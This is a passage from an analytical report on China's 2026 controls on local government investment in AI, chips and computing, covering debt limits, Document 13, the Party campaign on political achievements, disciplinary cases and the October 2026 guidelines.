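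Beijing restricted the most indebted places directly. *从"13 号文"看城投转型及未来投资方向* (Wen 温彦芳, 2026), an analysis for the credit-rating agency Dagong, describes an order reported in January 2024 that covered 12 provincial-level regions. Until their debt risk fell to a moderate level, these regions could start few new government projects other than basic public services and major national schemes. They included Chongqing, Gansu and Inner Mongolia, which all have large plans for AI or computing. The exception for national schemes probably protected part of the computing hubs there. Private companies could still build with their own money, so the order restricted data-centre projects funded by county governments more than those of companies such as Alibaba.

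The State Council went further in April 2026 with Document No. 13, which forbids local governments to avoid approval by registering a public project as the private business of a state-owned company. It also holds officials responsible for life for their investment decisions. According to Wen, a project is public if a financing vehicle borrows the money but expects the government to repay it or guarantee the income. The State Council can also approve a temporary halt to new projects in an industry with disorderly competition.

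Rich cities had far more room to spend. Shenzhen's audit office reported in *深圳市2025年度本级预算执行和其他财政收支审计工作报告* (2026) that general budget revenue raised in the city, including the central government's share, stayed above 1 trillion yuan for a fifth year. Shenzhen's planned public investment rose by 15.5 billion yuan even as the city reviewed its subsidies and removed some. Debt controls are therefore a blunt way to prevent duplicated investment. They restrict cities according to their ability to pay, which stops some of the weakest projects but doesn't stop wealthy cities from building similar robot factories.

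A lack of cash may even make investment funds more attractive to cities. Since August 2024 they have lost much of their freedom to offer tax breaks and selective subsidies. They can still buy stakes in companies, which count as assets in their accounts and can attract several times as much money from other investors. Foreign investors have adapted too. Yicai's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups* reported in November 2026 that multinational venture firms were moving from offshore dollar funds towards partnerships with local government funds.

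### What auditors found

The poorest counties were too short of money to risk any on chip companies. In June 2026 Auditor General Hou Kai reported that local governments in dozens of counties had diverted nearly 28 billion yuan of agricultural funds. They used it to repay debts, support state-owned companies and cover basic running costs, according to Caixin's *China Audit Reveals Billions of Rural Funds Diverted for Local Debt* (2026).

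CCTV News' *2025年度审计工作报告发布 中央财政赤字与预算持平* (2026) reports that auditors found local bodies misusing some of the proceeds of the central government's very long-term bonds. Some of the money for urban pipe networks was diverted, obtained by fraud or left unspent. A city can leave money unspent while it struggles to pay for other things, because each grant or bond is tied to a purpose and the city may lack a suitable project for it.

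Local governments used state-owned companies to get around the debt rules. They took on new hidden debt through these companies and pretended to have cleared old debt, according to the broker's summary in 中财网. In August, Caixin's *Audits Flag Trading Irregularities and Rising Risks at Local State Firms* (2026) reported that audits in 15 provincial-level regions had found mismanagement, unauthorised trading and rising investment risk at local state firms. Caixin's Chinese-language report on the same audits says some provinces now rank these firms' investments among their main financial risks, alongside local debt.

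By the end of April 2026, the authorities had disciplined more than 3,690 people over problems found in the previous year's national audit, but that total covers every kind of public spending. The published findings do not single out AI or chips. They are good evidence that local finances were strained and that state companies hid part of the strain, but weaker evidence that technology projects caused it. Property, roads and ordinary running costs probably account for far more of the debt than technology does.

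### Share listings and the case for a bubble

All these funds get their money back mainly through stock market listings, which the authorities made easier. In 2025 they added a "growth tier" to the STAR Market, the Shanghai stock exchange's board for technology companies. In July 2026 Shanghai said it would let AI and nuclear fusion start-ups list there before they made a profit (Nurmamat 2026, *Shanghai to launch 'choke point' tech funds, relax some pre-profit listing rules*). The state sets the conditions for such listings, but it also often owns part of the company and gains from a high share price.

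A company without profits is hard to value. Suppose investors value an AI chip designer at 100 billion yuan when it has annual sales of 1 billion and loses 500 million a year. If they eventually value it at 25 times annual profit, it will need to earn 4 billion yuan a year to justify the 100 billion valuation. With a profit margin of 20 percent, that requires sales of 20 billion, twenty times the present level. If sales grew by 50 percent a year, reaching that level would take more than seven years, and investors who bought at the original valuation would still have earned no return.

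The best argument that Chinese technology shares were in a bubble is that their prices rose much faster than companies' profits and output. In 2025 the ChiNext index of growth companies listed in Shenzhen rose 49.6 percent, while the profits of larger manufacturers grew 5 percent and the output of high-tech manufacturers 9.4 percent, by the NDRC's figures. Allowing more loss-making companies to list also gives investors more chances to buy shares in the hope of future profits. State funds under pressure to exit their investments have reason to bring companies to market while prices are high, whether or not the companies are ready.

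There is also a serious case against calling this a bubble. Demand for Chinese AI chips far exceeds what SMIC can make, and export controls keep out much of the foreign competition, so sales could plausibly grow very fast. The broader Shanghai index rose only 18.4 percent in 2025. One good year can also be a recovery from low prices, and the ChiNext index includes many companies unrelated to AI.

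But the chip shortage supports high share prices less than it seems to. A designer that depends on SMIC cannot increase its sales twentyfold unless SMIC has the capacity to make its chips, and every rival is counting on the same production lines. At least some of them must fall short of such forecasts, even if Chinese demand for AI keeps growing. A bubble in the weaker chip designers is therefore likely, though a company with secure production and regular customers could still be worth a high price. If prices fell, ordinary shareholders would bear much of the loss, along with any local government funds that had not yet sold.

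## New rules and punishments for officials, January to September 2026

The authorities could already punish officials for reckless investment under Party discipline rules before the October guidelines, which promised to hold people responsible for major losses. In 2026 the leadership added a Party-wide campaign, lifetime responsibility for decisions on government projects, and an order to investigators to be stricter.

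### The campaign on political achievements

On 20 January 2026 Xi addressed provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School in Beijing. According to a feature in Zhejiang Daily (2026), he told them that a correct view of political achievements starts from actual conditions and produces lasting results that benefit people. An official with a wrong view acts for personal or small-group interests, rushes, fakes results and builds "vanity projects" (政绩工程) that mainly advance the official's own career, leaving others with the burdens and hidden risks.

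Xi also warned of a vicious circle in which officials fabricate numbers and are promoted because of them. A March commentary in Zhejiang Online describes a recent case in a province that ranked its counties every quarter on industrial output and similar measures. Over three years, 34 companies in one county overstated their output by a total of 3.5 billion yuan. Some departments and townships hired agents to fake paperwork for investment projects, which inflated reported investment by more than 4 billion yuan.

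Xi had been making such complaints for years. In June 2013 he criticised officials who made rash decisions, left a pile of bad debts and still won promotion, and he called for officials to be held responsible for life. In July 2025 he demanded punishment for the worst illegal efforts to attract investment. That December he promised to hold officials strictly accountable if they rushed ahead regardless of reality and started projects everywhere. In an instruction of 5 February 2026, he acknowledged that the Party had worked on the problem for many years with only some success. Inspections and investigations still found many serious cases.

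The Central Committee's General Office launched the campaign that month. It ran from the end of the Spring Festival holiday in late February to the end of July. China Daily's *正确政绩观 correct understanding of governance performance* (2026) reports that it focused on leaders at county level and above, especially the top official in each place. These are largely the people who approve local factories and computing centres.

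Officials had to study Xi's remarks and the Party's recommendations for the new five-year plan, and look for problems in their own work. They had to correct what they could at once, and repeal or revise local rules that encouraged the wrong kind of achievement. They also had to ask the public for complaints and let people judge the results. Xinhua reports that the General Office wanted all this done together rather than in stages.

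A state optics research institute in Xi'an described its own campaign in an internal magazine. In April, 33 leaders and managers read Xi's remarks in four classes, some of which also watched films about good and bad officials. The institute collected 98 comments from staff and later asked 203 people to rate its response. About 97.5 percent said they were satisfied, perhaps partly out of caution, since the institute's leaders had organised the vote. Officials in a county government, which had much more public money to misuse, went through the same basic programme.

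The campaign also covered technology. An article from Qiushi's website, which the institute reprinted, criticised places that blindly start high-end projects and chase fashionable industries without regard to their industrial base. It also criticised science parks, laboratories and innovation centres that open with a ceremony and then stand idle. But the article called for patience with long research and tolerance of failure, so an official could cite it to defend an expensive, risky project.

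### Why the campaign came in 2026

In his January speech, Xi gave two reasons for the timing: 2026 was the first year of a new five-year plan, and leaders of provinces, cities, counties and townships were about to change. A new Party secretary wants to make a mark with new projects, and a new plan offers a chance to name new industries. Xi had warned in April 2023 that officials tend to rush into projects and "change tracks" after a change of leadership. Fang and colleagues similarly found that cities are less likely to keep their target industries when their leaders change.

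Warning officials before they committed money made sense, but the campaign came rather late for that. All the provinces had published their plans two months before the campaign ended.

The leadership continued to pursue the subject after July. On 22 August a full meeting of the CCDI listed both the correct view of achievements and discipline during the change of local leaders among its tasks for the rest of the year.

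### Lifetime responsibility under Document 13

Document 13, the State Council General Office's opinions on reforming investment approval, is dated 8 April 2026 and became public a week later. Xinhua's *China to further reform investment approval system to boost efficiency* (2026) focuses mainly on one purpose, approving projects faster and expanding "effective investment". Caixin's *China Imposes Lifetime Accountability for Officials’ Investment Decisions* (2026) emphasises the other, controlling local debt and industrial overcapacity.

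Lifetime responsibility means that officials remain liable for a decision after they transfer or retire. In the passage that Wen quotes, officials can be punished only if the decision broke the rules and caused major losses or other serious harm. When the NDRC promised in 2020 to hold a project's supporters responsible, it did not mention a breach of rules.

This condition protects officials from punishment for bad luck, but it also exempts much of the behaviour that causes a glut. In the ten-city example, all ten mayors could follow every rule, and none would be liable under Document 13.

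Stricter approval may stop some bad projects before anyone has to be blamed for them. A government project needs a proposal, a feasibility study, a preliminary design and an approved budget. Important projects in key regions and industries also go to a higher level of government for review. Wen expects this to take some major decisions away from local governments with heavy debts or little revenue of their own. A provincial government can see that three of its cities want similar computing centres, a duplication that a city may overlook or ignore when it reviews its own plan.

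Document 13 is also meant to stop officials from disguising government projects as company projects. Suppose a county wants a computing centre that costs 500 million yuan. The county's financing vehicle registers it as an ordinary business investment, borrows the money and signs a contract under which the county will cover any shortfall in income. The county still carries the risk, so Document 13 treats the centre as a government project. Disguising the project breaches the rules, so officials who approved the disguise could be liable for life if the centre made major losses.

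### Investments that fall outside it

Companies face much lighter controls when they invest their own money. The State Council's *政府核准的投资项目目录(2016年本)* (2016) lists the company projects that need government approval, and companies only have to register the rest. Document 13 orders an update of this catalogue and, according to Xinhua (2026), also requires officials to check whether registered projects fit industrial policy. Most private chip plants and data centres probably still need only registration.

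Document 13 defines a government project by who provides the capital or bears the debt, and does not single out AI or chips. The table gives the most likely result for some typical investments.

| Investment | Does lifetime responsibility apply? |
|---|---|
| A city builds a computing centre with public money | Yes |
| A financing vehicle builds one and the city guarantees its income | Yes, even if registered as a company project |
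| A city puts capital directly into a company to build a chip plant | Probably |
| A city's investment fund buys shares in a chip designer | Probably not |
| A private company builds a robot factory on cheap city land | Probably not |
| Alibaba builds a data centre with its own money | No |

Fund stakes are probably the most important gap. Document 13 covers the approval of construction projects, and buying shares in an existing chip designer does not require a construction project. The 2025 fund rules also allow normal losses, so a mayor worried about lifetime responsibility has a reason to support an industry through a fund and let the company build the factory.

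The temporary controls for sectors with disorderly competition can apply to private projects. MLex's *China may suspend investment approvals in disorderly sectors under reform guideline* (2026) also describes these controls. According to Wen, they can suspend registration as well as approval. A private robot maker that could normally build after registering its project would then have to wait. If the state bans a type of project altogether, officials must refuse it public money, land, energy, water and environmental clearance.

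This provision fits the ten-city problem better than any other part of Document 13, because the State Council can use it to limit the number of plants without proving that any single mayor did wrong. But the provision names no industry, and the State Council would have to use it against industries it also promotes. The State Council would also have to act early, because a halt after ten plants have opened would not reduce the surplus and would protect their owners from new competitors.

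### Party discipline and its penalties

Party discipline applies to an official's conduct whatever the type of investment, so it can cover cases that Document 13 misses. Article 57 of the Party's disciplinary regulations, as revised in December 2023, applies to leading officials whose mistaken view of achievements leads them to act against the Party's development policy and cause "relatively large" losses. That is a lower threshold than the major losses in Document 13.

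| Seriousness of the case | Penalty under Article 57 |
|---|---|
| Relatively large losses | Warning or serious warning |
| More serious | Removal from Party posts, or probation within the Party |
| Serious | Expulsion from the Party |

Wasteful vanity projects carry a heavier penalty, either within the normal range or above it. The 2023 revision also moved them from offences against the public to offences against political discipline, which the Party treats as especially serious.

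According to Wang Qi, a professor at the Central Party School, investigators must establish that the official went against the Party's development policy and caused a loss, either deliberately or through negligence. Negligence includes a lack of ability or a mistaken judgement, for example when an official has not properly studied whether a project is useful or feasible. Investigators also consider how much money the official spent, how angry local people are, and whether the official knew the decision was wrong. On this reading, an official who backed a chip plant without checking its promoters could face punishment even without taking a bribe.

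The Party can also move officials to less important jobs, demote them or remove them from their posts. If their conduct amounts to abuse of power or dereliction of duty, prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

In practice the penalties vary greatly. In Xi County, Henan, officials ordered workers to trim roadside weeds to about 10 centimetres. They also painted walls and added tiles to 12 houses that visitors could see from the road, while neglecting the rest of the village. Xinhua reported in December 2023 that the county's Party secretary had received a warning and a predecessor a serious warning, the two lightest penalties.

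Officials also have a recognised defence. In 2016 Xi told the Party to make three distinctions when it judges mistakes:

- errors from inexperience while trying out reforms, as opposed to knowing violations
- errors in experiments that superiors had not restricted, as opposed to conduct that continued after a ban
- unintended errors made for the sake of development, as opposed to violations for private gain

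Xi later compared officials to people washing dishes: the more they wash, the more likely they are to break a bowl. Qiushi reprinted both remarks on 1 March 2026, just as the campaign was starting. A mayor who lost money on AI chips could easily claim to have made an honest mistake in a new field. Each explicit ban weakens that defence, because the official can no longer claim that superiors had set no limits. Document 13 and the 2025 ban on funds set up to attract investment may therefore matter even if officials rarely enforce them directly.

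### The CCDI's notice and the Panzhihua case

During the campaign the CCDI issued a notice on stricter accountability for officials who violate the correct view of political achievements. On 15 June 2026 its general office published five typical cases, which Xinhua reported in full.

| Official | Conduct that the CCDI criticised |
|---|---|
| Ren Huashan, Party secretary of Wen'an county, Hebei | Started several redevelopment projects at once without enough money, and pushed a tourist attraction that occupied land illegally |
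| Wang Chengbing, Party secretary of Jinxi county, Jiangxi | Brought in polluting chemical companies and ordered regulators to go easy on them |
| Long Yong, head and later Party secretary of Panzhihua's West District, Sichuan | Chose industries without proper study and signed investment deals that mostly came to nothing |
| Yang Tiancai, Party secretary of Xingbin district, Guangxi | Let government debt grow sharply and built a riverside park without land approval |
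| Liu Xuewu, general manager of Inner Mongolia Transport Group | Used nominal trades in coal and other goods to lend money and increase reported revenue |

Long's case is the closest of the five to the investment rushes in technology. He ran the West District of Panzhihua, a mining and steel city in southwestern China, from 2013 to 2021. He decided to develop three groups of industries: vanadium-titanium casting, new materials made from the same metals, and rehabilitation devices. He chose them without organising any research, asking experts to assess the plans or properly consulting the district's other leaders.

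The district then paid large subsidies. Some of the projects did not comply with national policy, and their production lines stopped as soon as they were complete. Officials could have discovered the noncompliance before construction, without predicting demand.

Long also organised dozens of events to attract investors. Companies signed agreements worth several billion yuan, but less than 7 percent of the promised investment arrived. Most of the investment planned for HSMC, the failed Wuhan chip company, also did not arrive. District leaders can report signed totals immediately, even though they are a poor measure of investment.

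Panzhihua is known for its vanadium and titanium ore, so two of Long's three choices had some connection to local resources. Xi's advice to suit local conditions is commonly read as a call to choose such industries, but a city that does so can still waste money if nobody checks the individual projects.

Long was a vice-mayor of Panzhihua when he was punished. Ren and Wang had also moved up to posts in a city and a provincial government. The Party could evidently pursue officials for old decisions without relying on Document 13. But the promotions show that superiors can overlook bad investments for a long time, or even reward them.

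The Party expelled all five officials and sent them for prosecution, but each also faced other serious accusations of breaking discipline and the law, which the CCDI did not describe. It is impossible to tell how much of the punishment was for bad investment, or whether investigators would have opened a case for that alone. None of the five cases concerned AI or chips.

### Whether anyone was punished over AI or chips

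The closest case in the CCDI's published notices involves a government guidance fund, the type of fund that cities use to invest in technology. Jiang Duntao was Party secretary of Zibo, in Shandong, from 2019 to 2022 and later a vice-mayor of Chongqing. In Zibo he promoted "financial investment attraction", using finance to bring in business. According to the CCDI, he brought in a private company against the rules, without an assessment or a collective decision. He then had state-owned companies raise money and set up the fund, but let the private company control how the fund used the money. His failure to supervise the fund put a huge amount of state money at risk.

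Jiang also argued that a government that did not borrow was not doing its job. He pushed through several projects that he knew the city could not afford, creating a huge amount of new debt. He too faced other serious charges, and the Party expelled him and sent him for prosecution. The case is evidence that the Party will punish misuse of such funds, but it does not show that anyone has been punished for overbuilding in AI, because the CCDI did not name the industries that the fund invested in.

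Other cases from the campaign had little to do with industrial investment. The CCDI and the campaign's central office criticised a poor county in Sichuan for budgeting 1.49 million yuan for three tourism songs, and the Hubei tourism department and a college under it for budgeting 3 million yuan for one. They also punished executives of a state aviation company after a drunken incident at Frankfurt airport delayed a flight by 68 minutes, and described this too as a distorted view of political achievements. Because the definition is so broad, a large number of punishments under the campaign would not prove that the Party was acting against wasteful investment.

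In May 2026 Xinhua warned about local governments competing for computing projects, according to *Competition in the computing power investment sector intensifies* (2026), an article on an investment-promotion website. Some places had blindly followed the trend, tried to outbid each other with subsidies and built computing facilities under the guise of other projects. But no official seems to have been publicly punished for an idle computing centre or a failed chip plant between January and September 2026. Local discipline bodies may have handled such cases with little publicity.

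The delay between a decision and its punishment may explain much of this. Long's conduct began in 2013, Yang's in 2017 and Jiang's in 2019, while the boom in computing centres began only in 2022. Many centres were still new in 2026, and their owners could plausibly argue that customers would come. Investigators may also hesitate to punish officials for building what Beijing had asked them to build. They could therefore still bring cases against those who approved the weakest centres, most easily where officials hid debts or skipped the required studies.

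## What the October 2026 guidelines say about bubbles, policy abuse and blame

The October guidelines added little that investigators could use. The main restraints are two sentences in the seventh and last part of the text Xinhua published, after all 19 measures that promote technology. The guidelines do not cap investment, name an overbuilt industry or create a penalty. But complaints that Xi and the NDRC had made mostly in speeches and at press conferences now appear in a joint document of the Central Committee and the State Council. CCTV's *Focus Interview*, a current affairs programme, described the document as the first national policy roadmap for new quality productive forces.

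Other passages set milder limits without mentioning punishment. Research facilities should not duplicate one another. Clusters of emerging industries should complement each other and avoid "involution-style" competition. Drones and commercial space flight should develop in an orderly way, provided they are safe.

### Two sentences of restraint

One of the two sentences lists what "all regions and relevant departments" should avoid. The other, on abuse and blame, applies to leading officials at every level. In Party usage the term includes the heads of state-owned companies, and one of the five officials whose cases the CCDI publicised in June ran a state transport group. Neither sentence applies to private founders.

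| What officials must not do | Conduct it most plausibly covers | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Drift from the real economy (脱实向虚) | Putting money into speculation instead of production | How much finance is too much |
| Want everything big and complete (贪大求全) | Building a whole supply chain where one part would suit the place | What size suits a given place |
| Create bubbles (搞泡沫化) | Backing too many projects, or driving up share prices | Which kind of bubble counts |
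| Hollow out industry or leave gaps in it | Letting old factories close before new ones can replace them | How long to keep the old ones |
| Blindly pursue the new (盲目求新) | Neglecting existing industries for fashionable ones | How to recognise a well-judged early bet |
| Abuse policies in the name of new quality productive forces | Using the slogan as cover for breaking rules | Which policies and which rules |
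| Cause major losses through rushes, blind investment and the like | Approving projects without regard to demand | The size of the loss, the time limit, the investigating body and honest failure |

The word "bubble" is ambiguous even in context. In the guidelines it appears beside a reference to drift from the real economy, which officials normally use to mean speculation, so it could cover share prices. In answers published the same day, the NDRC paired bubbles with rushes into new industries and said the remedy was to respect local conditions. This suggests duplicated factories, because a city's local conditions have little to do with technology share prices in Shanghai. The leadership may well have meant both, but mayors can do much more about factories than about share prices.

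The passage on hollowing-out reflects a separate worry, that cities are neglecting older industries. The NDRC says places should keep old industries until new ones are stable, so that people do not lose their jobs in between. This makes sense for a steel town with few other employers. But it also keeps old and new plants running side by side, so it does not fix overcapacity.

The warning against blindly pursuing the new is probably the most useful restraint for a city with few engineers. The NDRC said that upgrading traditional industries is also a way to develop new quality productive forces, and the guidelines list mining, metals, chemicals, textiles, shipbuilding and several others. A mayor in a textile town can therefore report progress by automating the mills rather than attracting a robot maker. However, the tax breaks and funding for such upgrades could add capacity in the older industries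 instead.

### What an official could answer for

Under the guidelines, an official who breaks a rule in the name of new quality productive forces has abused policy even if nobody loses money. The blame that the guidelines promise requires a major loss but not a breach of rules, whereas lifetime responsibility under Document 13 requires both. On paper, then, a mayor who followed every approval procedure but built a heavily loss-making plant because neighbouring cities had one could be punished under the guidelines but not under Document 13.

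The promise is too vague for investigators to use by itself. It gives no figure for a "major" loss. A loss of 100 million yuan would be small for Shenzhen, but it would equal a quarter to a third of annual revenue in the county that borrowed for an industrial park. It is also unclear when a loss counts. A financing vehicle may keep an idle computing centre in its accounts at the price it paid, and a government investment fund with a ten-year term may not have a final result until the mid-2030s. The guidelines set no time limit, though the Panzhihua case shows that the Party can go back more than a decade.

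The leadership also did not name a body to investigate. The CCDI and its local branches enforce Party discipline, auditors look for losses and prosecutors bring criminal charges, so each would presumably act under its existing rules. The guidelines tell them to be strict without specifying which cases to take.

Discipline falls on individual officials, so it is also hard to decide whom to punish for a rush that many joined. If twenty cities lose money on robots, investigators could punish officials in all twenty, in the last few to join or in those with the largest losses. Latecomers are the most obvious targets, since Fang and colleagues found that cities that joined late chose industries that suited them less well. The first city to invest could lose just as much without having followed anyone.

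The guidelines contain no exemption for honest failure. Officials would have to rely on other documents, such as the 2025 rules on government investment funds or Xi's three distinctions between forgivable and unforgivable mistakes. The word "blind" also gives them some protection, because an official who studied demand, consulted experts and still lost money did not invest blindly in the ordinary sense of the word.

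In *新质生产力发展迎来新部署，如何推动政策落地见效？*, Gao Zhengyang (高政扬, 2026), a researcher at Sushang Bank, proposes giving future industries technical targets for each stage and leaving room for competing approaches. Officials would face tougher assessment and blame for duplicated construction, low-quality investment attraction and projects unrelated to demand. Gao argues that a single timetable would force young technologies to show a profit too early and let mature industries keep expanding. The proposal would be a clear improvement, because officials would know before they invested which failures the Party was likely to forgive. The guidelines treat emerging and future industries separately, but not for blame.

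### What the NDRC means by policy abuse

The best guide to the ban on abuse is the interview that an unnamed NDRC official gave on 9 October. According to Xinhua, the official said that governments should improve market conditions, correct market failures and keep competition orderly. They must not use the name of new quality productive forces for three things in particular:

- predatory investment attraction (恶性招商引资)
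- copycat projects
- careless spending, or "burning money"

The official did not define any of these terms. Predatory investment attraction presumably means cities outbidding one another for the same company. If one city illegally refunds a robot maker's taxes to lure it from another, the country loses the tax revenue and gains no new output. A copycat project could be a computing centre that a county approves because a neighbouring county has one. "Burning money" usually describes start-ups spending investors' cash to win customers, but here it refers to officials spending public money.

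This list is broader than the text it explains. The guidelines forbid officials from abusing policies "in violation of rules" (违规), but the NDRC official left out that condition and listed some conduct that is often legal, such as following a trend, which no general rule forbids. Under the NDRC's reading, the ban covers most of the behaviour that leads to gluts, but investigators who keep to the text must first find a rule that the accused official broke.

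The text of the guidelines has more authority than the interview. In the longest version of the interview, in *Beijing News*, the official introduced the passage with "my understanding is" (我理解). Xinhua and *People's Daily* cut those words. The list is therefore a well-informed interpretation by the agency that will help carry out the guidelines, but it isn't a binding definition.

Subsidy fraud is a different problem. If a robot company invents sales to claim a subsidy of 20 million yuan, it has cheated the city, and ordinary law already deals with that. If the city offered the subsidy only because its neighbours did, its officials have backed a copycat project, whether or not the sales were real. Both problems occurred at HSMC, where the promoters lied about who they were and the district paid without checking. Officials who knowingly help a company fake its paperwork could be guilty of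 both.

Fraud is usually easier to prove than abuse because it leaves false invoices or contracts. To prove abuse, an investigator has to show that officials used the slogan as a pretext, which is difficult when the slogan covers nearly every advanced industry and the upgrading of old ones.

### Who keeps watch

The guidelines assign monitoring to the NDRC and the office of the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission. The commission, chaired by Xi, is the Party body that directs economic policy. Its office and the NDRC are to coordinate theoretical research, strategic planning, work across regions and departments, and the tracking and evaluation of results.

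The commission's office adds political weight that the NDRC lacks. A province has the same rank as a central ministry, so the NDRC can't simply give orders to a provincial Party secretary. The secretary will listen more carefully to an office that works for Xi. Together the two bodies could add up the robot factories or computing centres that all 31 provinces plan to build and compare the total with likely demand, information that individual mayors don't have.

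The guidelines do not oblige them to do this, and set no indicators, schedule or duty to publish the results. Neither body can expel an official from the Party, so at most they could pass their findings to the CCDI. The NDRC also helps to write the plans that promote these industries, so it is poorly placed to judge whether those plans have gone too far. In the interview, however, it was rather frank about the problems and said that the guidelines were partly meant to correct them.

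### The measures that push investment up

The 19 measures mostly encourage more spending on technology. The leadership wants a national computing network, further work on "Eastern Data, Western Computing" and a stronger supply of computing power, algorithms and data. It wants to fully implement "AI Plus", a national programme to bring AI into other industries. It calls for a mechanism to increase investment and share risk in future industries, which include quantum technology, fusion, brain-computer interfaces and AI-controlled robots. It also promises more support for patient capital, meaning money from investors who will wait many years for a return.

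These measures are consistent with the warnings, since a government can reasonably want more good projects and fewer bad ones. Some should even reduce gluts by creating demand. The guidelines call for more places where companies can try out new technology, including national pilot bases for industrial AI. Liu Zhenzhong, of a research institute under the NDRC, said these bases would make it much cheaper for companies to experiment, according to 华尔街见闻's *中共中央、国务院：部署19项重点举措，全面实施“人工智能+”行动*, a news summary from the day the guidelines were published. The guidelines also call for an "efficient" supply of computing, which officials could achieve partly by making better use of idle centres.

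Even the guidelines' main measure of success could restrain excess investment. The leadership defines new quality productive forces by a large rise in total factor productivity, as Xi did in January 2024. In the earlier example of ten cities and one market, four plants costing 400 million yuan in total sell 400 units, and ten plants costing 1 billion yuan sell the same number. Output per yuan of capital is therefore 60 percent lower with ten plants. If the Party judged mayors by productivity, it would have a reason to mark down all ten. But the guidelines set no productivity target, and productivity is much harder to measure in a single city than construction spending or output.

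The two instructions conflict when cities try to follow both. The leadership gives all of them the same list of industries and asks each to judge whether its own conditions are suitable. As in the ten-city example, each could honestly conclude that it would gain from building, and only someone with authority over all of them could stop the surplus. The guidelines tell officials to treat the country as a single chessboard and improve the distribution of major industries, but they don't say which province should give way when two want the same industry. They also ask the east to help the centre, west and northeast develop emerging industries, which makes it harder for an interior province to decide that a new industry doesn't suit it.

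Electric cars show how hard it is for Beijing to stop promoting an industry. The Party left new-energy vehicles off its list of emerging industries in October 2025, but the guidelines include "smart, connected" new-energy vehicles among the emerging industries that officials should develop faster. The new wording is narrower and may refer mainly to software and self-driving, but most carmakers can call a new model smart and connected. A city that wants to keep subsidising its car factory therefore has a better argument than a year earlier.

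The NDRC also leaned towards promotion in its closing answer in the interview. It called carrying out the guidelines a "major political task" and asked for publicity and examples of good practice, but did not mention losses or blame.

Risk sharing could further weaken the threat of blame. If a city pays the full 100 million yuan for a project that fails, the loss is clearly the city's. If a national fund pays 40 million, an insurer 30 million and the city 30 million, the country loses the same amount, but no single body loses more than 40 million, and each can say that the others approved the project too. Sharing risk is still sensible for fusion or quantum computing, where no city should bear the whole cost of an experiment. It is much less suitable for a standard computing centre, where the main risk is a lack of customers, but the guidelines do not limit which costs the risk-sharing mechanism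 for future industries may cover.

The leadership asked officials to support future industries by making full use of "existing" fiscal policies and persuading outside investors to keep putting in more. It promised no new money from the budget, which fits with weak local finances and may restrain poorer cities more effectively than the warnings do. But much of the outside money could come from state-owned companies and banks, which would leave the state with most of the risk.

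### Warnings first or promotion first

News organisations described the document very differently. Reuters put tech bubbles in its headline and opened by saying that China would tighten oversight of its drive into advanced technology. Four of the article's ten paragraphs cover the warnings. The quotations are accurate, but "tighten oversight" somewhat overstates the guidelines, which assign monitoring to two existing bodies and grant them no new powers.

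Chinese state media mostly led with promotion. *China rolls out 19 measures for new quality productive forces* (Tao and Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, mentions curbing involution under the headline but leaves the warnings about speculative expansion and blame to the fourteenth of fifteen paragraphs. It also reports that high-tech manufacturers' output rose 16.7 percent in the year to August, against 5.2 percent for industry as a whole, and that industrial robot production rose 34.6 percent. The article presents these figures as signs of strength, but output alone can't confirm that, because factories may be producing more than they can sell at a profit.

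*Securities Daily* described the support for AI, venture capital and listings but left out the restraints. Its readers, mostly investors, could easily have concluded that Beijing wanted more money in technology without conditions.

People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, kept the list of abuses and the NDRC's warning that duplicated construction would waste huge resources. Xinhua's shorter version of the interview omitted that warning. Party officials are expected to read People's Daily, so the leadership probably wanted them to notice the warnings.

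The guidelines are closer in length and detail to the state media's account than to Reuters's. Reuters chose what was most newsworthy, since foreign readers already knew that Beijing supports technology. But a headline about tech bubbles can lead readers to assume that Beijing was reacting to a particular bubble.

### Whether gluts in AI and chips explain the warnings

The guidelines don't describe AI, computing or chips as overbuilt. The words "overcapacity" and "chip" do not appear in them. The only production capacity they mention is for grain, which they call for increasing. They also don't mention local government debt.

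The NDRC gave three reasons for issuing the document in October 2026. The document would put Xi's ideas into practice, guide the first year of the new five-year plan and deal with problems that had begun to appear. In the *Beijing News* version, the problems were that some places ignored traditional industries, some pursued growth without reform, and some chose the same emerging and future industries as everyone else. Only the last is about duplication. Elsewhere in the interview, the official said the guidelines' principles were meant to correct blind investment and rushes into emerging and future industries, but again named no industry.

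The official mentioned chips and AI only as industries that would keep growing. In the fuller text of the interview on Sina, a Chinese news portal, the official argued that China needs an "energy revolution" partly to meet rising demand for electricity from the national computing network, chips, AI and electric cars.

An earlier official document also counts against a simple link. In June 2025 an NDRC deputy director presented the State Council's *Report on the Development of New Quality Productive Forces* (translated by NPC Observer, 2025) to the legislature's Standing Committee. The report treated chips as a weakness, because China still depended on others for core technology, but listed the computing network, the world's second largest, as an achievement. It acknowledged that an imbalance between supply and demand had led to involution in "some industries", which it did not name. It also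 listed too little financial support for innovation as a challenge. That helps explain why the October guidelines promote patient capital and new kinds of loan, but does little to explain why they warn against overspending.

The argument for a link relies on public statements outside these documents, in which officials had criticised investment in several industries that the guidelines promote.

| Industry | Earlier official warning | Place in the October guidelines |
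|---|---|---|
| AI computing | Xi complained in July 2025 that provinces kept choosing it | Stronger supply and a national network |
| Humanoid robots | The NDRC warned of a bubble in November 2025 and of blind expansion in August 2026 | Faster adoption, with robots among the emerging industries |
| Electric cars | Xi's complaint of July 2025 also covered them | "Smart, connected" cars among the emerging industries |
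| Chips | The NDRC criticised blind projects in October 2020 | Not named |

Officials who wrote about rushes into emerging industries in October 2026 almost certainly remembered these warnings. Humanoid robots are the most likely to be among the industries they had in mind, because the latest warning about them came only six weeks earlier. AI computing is also likely, given Xi's complaint and the NDRC's review of local data centres.

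But the wording is older than most of the evidence of gluts in either industry. The NDRC official's words were nearly the same as those Xi used in March 2024, just after the briefing that covered solar panels and before most of the state's spending on computing centres. The warning therefore can't have begun as a response to idle AI centres. They may be part of the reason the leadership repeated it in a formal document and added the promise of blame, although the price wars in solar panels and electric cars could also have prompted this.

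Chips are the least likely target of the warning about bubbles. Earlier failed chip projects may have influenced the general language about losses, but by 2026 the leadership's main concern about advanced chips was that China could not make enough of them.

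## What has happened since October, and whether punishment restrains investment

By early December 2026, eight weeks after the leadership published the guidelines, no ministry or province appeared to have issued detailed rules on bubbles, blind investment or policy abuse, and the authorities did not seem to have publicly punished anyone under the new wording. Discipline cases can take years, however. Some follow-up may also be internal, because the text Xinhua published requires departments to report major matters to the Central Committee and the State Council.

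### What the NDRC promised in October

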